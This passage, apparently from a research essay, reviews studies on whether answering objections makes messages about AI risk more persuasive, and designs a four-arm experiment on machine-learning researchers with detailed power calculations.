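| O'Keefe's nonrefutational average | 65 studies | No | Generally | Persuasion | r = −.05 |
| Nuclear plant texts | British adults | Mostly not | Yes, along with other changes | Trust and support | More trust, less support |
| New vaccine messages | Adults in Japan | In one of two versions | Yes | Willingness to be vaccinated | Both beat the one-sided message for a severe disease |
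| Homeopathy, third experiment | Believers | Yes | Yes | Belief | Three of four two-sided versions changed fewer minds |
| Costello and colleagues, single message | Believers in conspiracy theories | Yes | No one-sided arm | Belief | Fell 11.8 points, against 1.5 in the control group |
| AI Impacts poll | American public | No | No, it varied by round | P(doom) | With objections, 7 up and 21 down. Without, 20% up and 15% down |
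| Kestin and Soares | Harvard audience | Yes, live | No, one group | P(doom) | 29 up, 6 down |
| Munk Debate | Toronto audience | Both sides argued | No, one group | Vote | 3 points toward the skeptics |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | AI experts | Not varied | No, only to different texts | Nine beliefs | No clear shift |

Unanswered objections tend to lower agreement, and answered ones tend to raise it slightly. The evidence for this pattern is mostly O'Keefe's two averages. The nuclear texts fit it, but the Japanese vaccine messages and the homeopathy experiment don't. Among the vaccine messages, even the one with an unanswered objection did better than the one that raised no objection.

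The AI Impacts poll and the Harvard event seem to fit the pattern only when we compare them with each other. Estimates fell in the poll, where objections went unanswered, and rose at Harvard, where somebody answered them. But the audiences were very different, with a median estimate of 70% at Harvard after the event, according to Kestin and Soares, compared with 11% in the poll. That difference could matter more than whether the objections were answered.

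### What the larger AI experiments varied

Several much larger experiments have tested messages about AI, but none seems to have compared one-sided and two-sided versions of the same argument.

In May 2024, a survey experiment divided 3,165 Americans into three groups. One read an article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read a matching article on its risks, and a control group read only a definition. Compared with the control, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and the benefit article raised it by 0.24. Both articles were one-sided, and the researchers recommended that future work show people positive and negative considerations together.

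Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. According to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), some participants saw headlines about AI catastrophe, some read about present harms such as discrimination, and others read about benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised fears of catastrophe, but people remained more worried about present harms. This helps answer the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction, but it doesn't show whether a warning should mention that complaint.

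In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

Everyone in this test chose among messages on all the themes, so there were no separate groups to compare. The test also didn't measure belief before and after reading, so a message's rank doesn't show how much it persuaded people. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would get the public to sign petitions or contact their representatives, rather than messages that would convince a skeptical researcher.

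More recent tests have the same gap. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the reactions of focus groups in July and August 2026. It recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to the Hugging Face attack, and only then to future catastrophes. This advice concerns the order of the arguments for concern, and participants were not randomly assigned to different versions.

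Other surveys show both sides to everyone. A University of Maryland questionnaire on AI policy (2025) tells all respondents that they will see arguments for and against each proposal. This is a fair way to find out what informed people think, but without a one-sided group for comparison, it can't show the effect of the opposing arguments.

The study with the closest design is about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, rather than AI risk. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) randomly gave 3,861 British adults a one-sided or two-sided article on the policy. They also randomly labeled half of the articles as written by ChatGPT, and were mainly interested in the effect of this label.

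The one-sided article was called "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK", and the two-sided one was called "UBI: A New Horizon or a Step Too Far?" The second title is neutral on UBI, and the article gave both the costs and benefits of the policy, so it was balanced rather than two-sided in the sense used here. A version of the experiment about AI risk would need the same conclusion and title in every arm.

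### Building the missing experiment

The participants would be published machine learning researchers. A week before reading anything, they would give their P(doom), say how much they agree with the message's conclusion, and choose their strongest objection from a list.

Costello and colleagues also measured belief before random assignment, so the message couldn't affect who counted as an opponent. The week's gap is useful because someone who has just typed "1%" may repeat it to seem consistent, and someone who has just named an objection may rehearse it while reading. The Army experimenters also left a week.

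The researchers would then read one of four texts: a control, a one-sided message, a nonrefutational message or a refutational message.

**The control** would be an article of the same length on an unrelated subject. In an experiment on election rumors, described by WashU (2026), the control group read about remote work and urban planning. Without a control, we might mistake changes that come from answering the same question twice for effects of the messages, which is a problem with the Harvard results.

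The control readers should also face the same attention checks. In the American experiment on benefits and risks, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, the check removed about a third of the article readers, and those who remained may have been more careful than the controls.

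The control also lets us check whether the one-sided message changes opinions. If it doesn't, we learn little from finding no difference between the one-sided and refutational messages, since the texts may just have been too weak. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that included a "Doomsday" packet for a similar reason, to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all.

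**Equal length** is hard to arrange. A reply to an objection is also an extra argument, and that extra argument could explain any advantage of the refutational message. Padding the one-sided message with empty sentences would equalize the word count but not the information.

A better solution is to put the reply's reasoning into the one-sided message as an ordinary argument. Here is how a passage about the off-switch might look in the one-sided version:

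> AI systems already do paid work for many companies, and the amount is growing. A company that depends on a system's revenue would be slow to turn it off, and might not notice for days that anything was wrong.

The refutational version replaces the first sentence with the objection:

> Many researchers object that we can always turn a system off if it behaves badly. But a company that depends on a system's revenue would be slow to turn it off, and might not notice for days that anything was wrong.

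The nonrefutational version has the objection but no reply:

> Many researchers object that we can always turn a system off if it behaves badly. AI systems already do a growing amount of paid work for many companies, such as writing software and answering customers' questions.

Each passage has 41 words. The refutational and one-sided versions contain the same reasoning, so a difference in their effects would come from stating the objection. The refutational and nonrefutational versions contain the same objection, so a difference in their effects would come from answering it. Comparing the one-sided and nonrefutational versions is less informative, because the one-sided version has an extra argument and the nonrefutational version has an objection.

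This is a strict test of openness. A writer deciding whether to use a page for objections or for further arguments would want a different one-sided version, with new arguments in place of the replies. Both questions are reasonable, but answering both in one experiment requires a fifth arm.

**Several arguments** should appear in every arm. The experimenters might write eight arguments for AI risk, produce all three versions of each, and give each reader one argument at random. With only one argument, the effect of a clumsy sentence in the refutational version could be mistaken for an effect of refutation.

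Trippenbach and colleagues had this problem even with three messages per theme. Their mental health messages scored badly on average, largely because of one that read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

**Skeptics should choose the objections.** An advocate may pick the ones that are easiest to answer and leave out readers' real doubts, as happened with the soldiers who were counting on Russian help. The skeptics should also check that each objection is accurate and each reply is fair, but they don't have to find the replies convincing.

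*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reports a precedent in AI policy, a poll on a California AI safety bill that the AI Policy Institute wrote with an economist who opposed the bill. The poll gave voters arguments from both sides, and 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters, while 28% agreed more with its opponents. Critics would find it harder to blame that result on slanted wording because an opponent helped write the poll.

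The researchers named their strongest objection a week earlier, so the experiment could also compare readers whose objection came up in the text with readers whose objection didn't. The older meta-analyses couldn't make this comparison.

**Experiments should measure belief and credibility with separate questions.** In Wang and colleagues' study, the ChatGPT label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced people's interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it. An experimenter who asked only about accuracy might have concluded that the label made the article less persuasive. The experiment should include at least two credibility questions, one about the author's honesty and one about competence, since admitting a flaw can make an author seem more honest but less competent.

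Everyone should answer the belief question by typing a number, and the question should state the time frame and describe the outcome. People in the AI Impacts poll gave substantially lower estimates when they answered with buttons than with the other formats, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. A LessWrong commenter also pointed out that "substantially disempowered", which the poll's question didn't define, could describe outcomes that aren't especially bad.

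The analysis should use odds rather than percentage points. A skeptic who goes from 1% to 2% roughly doubles their odds, and so does a reader who goes from 50% to 67%. In percentage points, the skeptic's change would count as 1 and the other reader's as 17, so the results would depend mostly on people who were never skeptical.

A skeptical message a week later would test resistance. Everyone would give their P(doom) again, read a real skeptic's case against AI risk, and then give it once more. Some of the objections should be new, because otherwise the refutational group might only be remembering prepared answers.

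The election experiment is a recent model for this. It included 4,293 registered voters, some of whom read a short article warning about a false rumor before they read a persuasive article promoting it. Belief in the rumor rose by 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among people without the warning and fell slightly among people with it. The benefit was smaller but still present a week later. An AI version should wait a week before the attack, as Lumsdaine and Janis did. An experiment that stopped after the first reading could miss an advantage that, like the one they found, appears only under attack.

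### How many researchers it would take

Suppose the refutational message beats the one-sided one by Allen's average, r = .076. To plan the experiment, we convert this to a standardized difference, d, which is the difference between the two arms' averages divided by the standard deviation within an arm:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.152 / 0.997 ≈ 0.15

Experimenters usually want 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is as large as they assume. The number of readers needed in each arm is

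n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / 0.0232 ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the choice of 80% power. Four arms would need about 2,700 people.

Field had 111 respondents. If each had read one of just two versions, an experiment without a baseline would have had about a 13% chance of detecting a difference this small. He emailed 1,090 people, and 8% of them continued past the reading. At that rate, getting 2,700 finishers would require about 34,000 invitations.

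Measuring belief beforehand reduces the number a lot. Researchers' estimates may range from below 1% to above 90%, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the message. If we know where each person started, we can predict much of their final answer and look for the message's effect in what remains. When the correlation between the first and second answers is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ²:

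| Correlation between answers | Readers per arm | Four arms | Invitations at Field's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 676 | 2,704 | 34,000 |
| .5 | 507 | 2,028 | 25,000 |
| .7 | 345 | 1,380 | 17,000 |
| .9 | 129 | 516 | 6,500 |

A correlation of .7 between people's first and later answers would cut the number of participants needed roughly in half. The correlation could be lower if the experimenters recruited only skeptics, because first answers that all fall between 0% and 5% vary little. Averaging answers to several questions about belief would raise the correlation, since one careless answer would matter less.

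The arms don't have to be the same size either. The expected difference between refutational and nonrefutational messages is nearly twice as large as the one between refutational and one-sided messages, so it takes fewer people to detect. With a correlation of .7, the experimenters could put 345 people in each of the refutational and one-sided arms and 100 in each of the others. They would need 890 people in total, and so about 11,000 invitations, compared with roughly 16,000 for the latest large survey of AI researchers. The experiment is possible, but it would use up much of the field's goodwill, and each extra session that loses a fifth of the participants would raise the starting number by a quarter.

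These figures are probably too low. Part of Allen's .076 may come from the extra information in the replies, which the strict one-sided version also contains. If the effect of openness alone is only half as large, the experiment would need four times as many people.

Showing that skeptics respond differently from everyone else would also take more people. Suppose half of the participants are skeptics, and the advantage of refutation is 0.15 standard deviations larger for them than for the others. Detecting that difference takes four times as many people as detecting an average advantage of 0.15, or about 1,380 per arm even with the baseline. An experiment that recruited only skeptics would need far fewer people and could show that refutation works on them, but not that it works better on them than on other researchers.

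The experiment needs enough arguments as well as enough readers. The rough prediction interval for refutational messages, from −.17 to .33, implies that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25 in d. If all of that variation came from the arguments, the experimenters would need about 22 of them to estimate the average effect for AI risk arguments in general with 80% power, even with unlimited readers. If the arguments accounted for half of that standard deviation, and differences between audiences and subjects for the rest, six would be enough with unlimited readers, and a real experiment would need more. Eight arguments would therefore be a reasonable start, and other teams could repeat the test with their own arguments.
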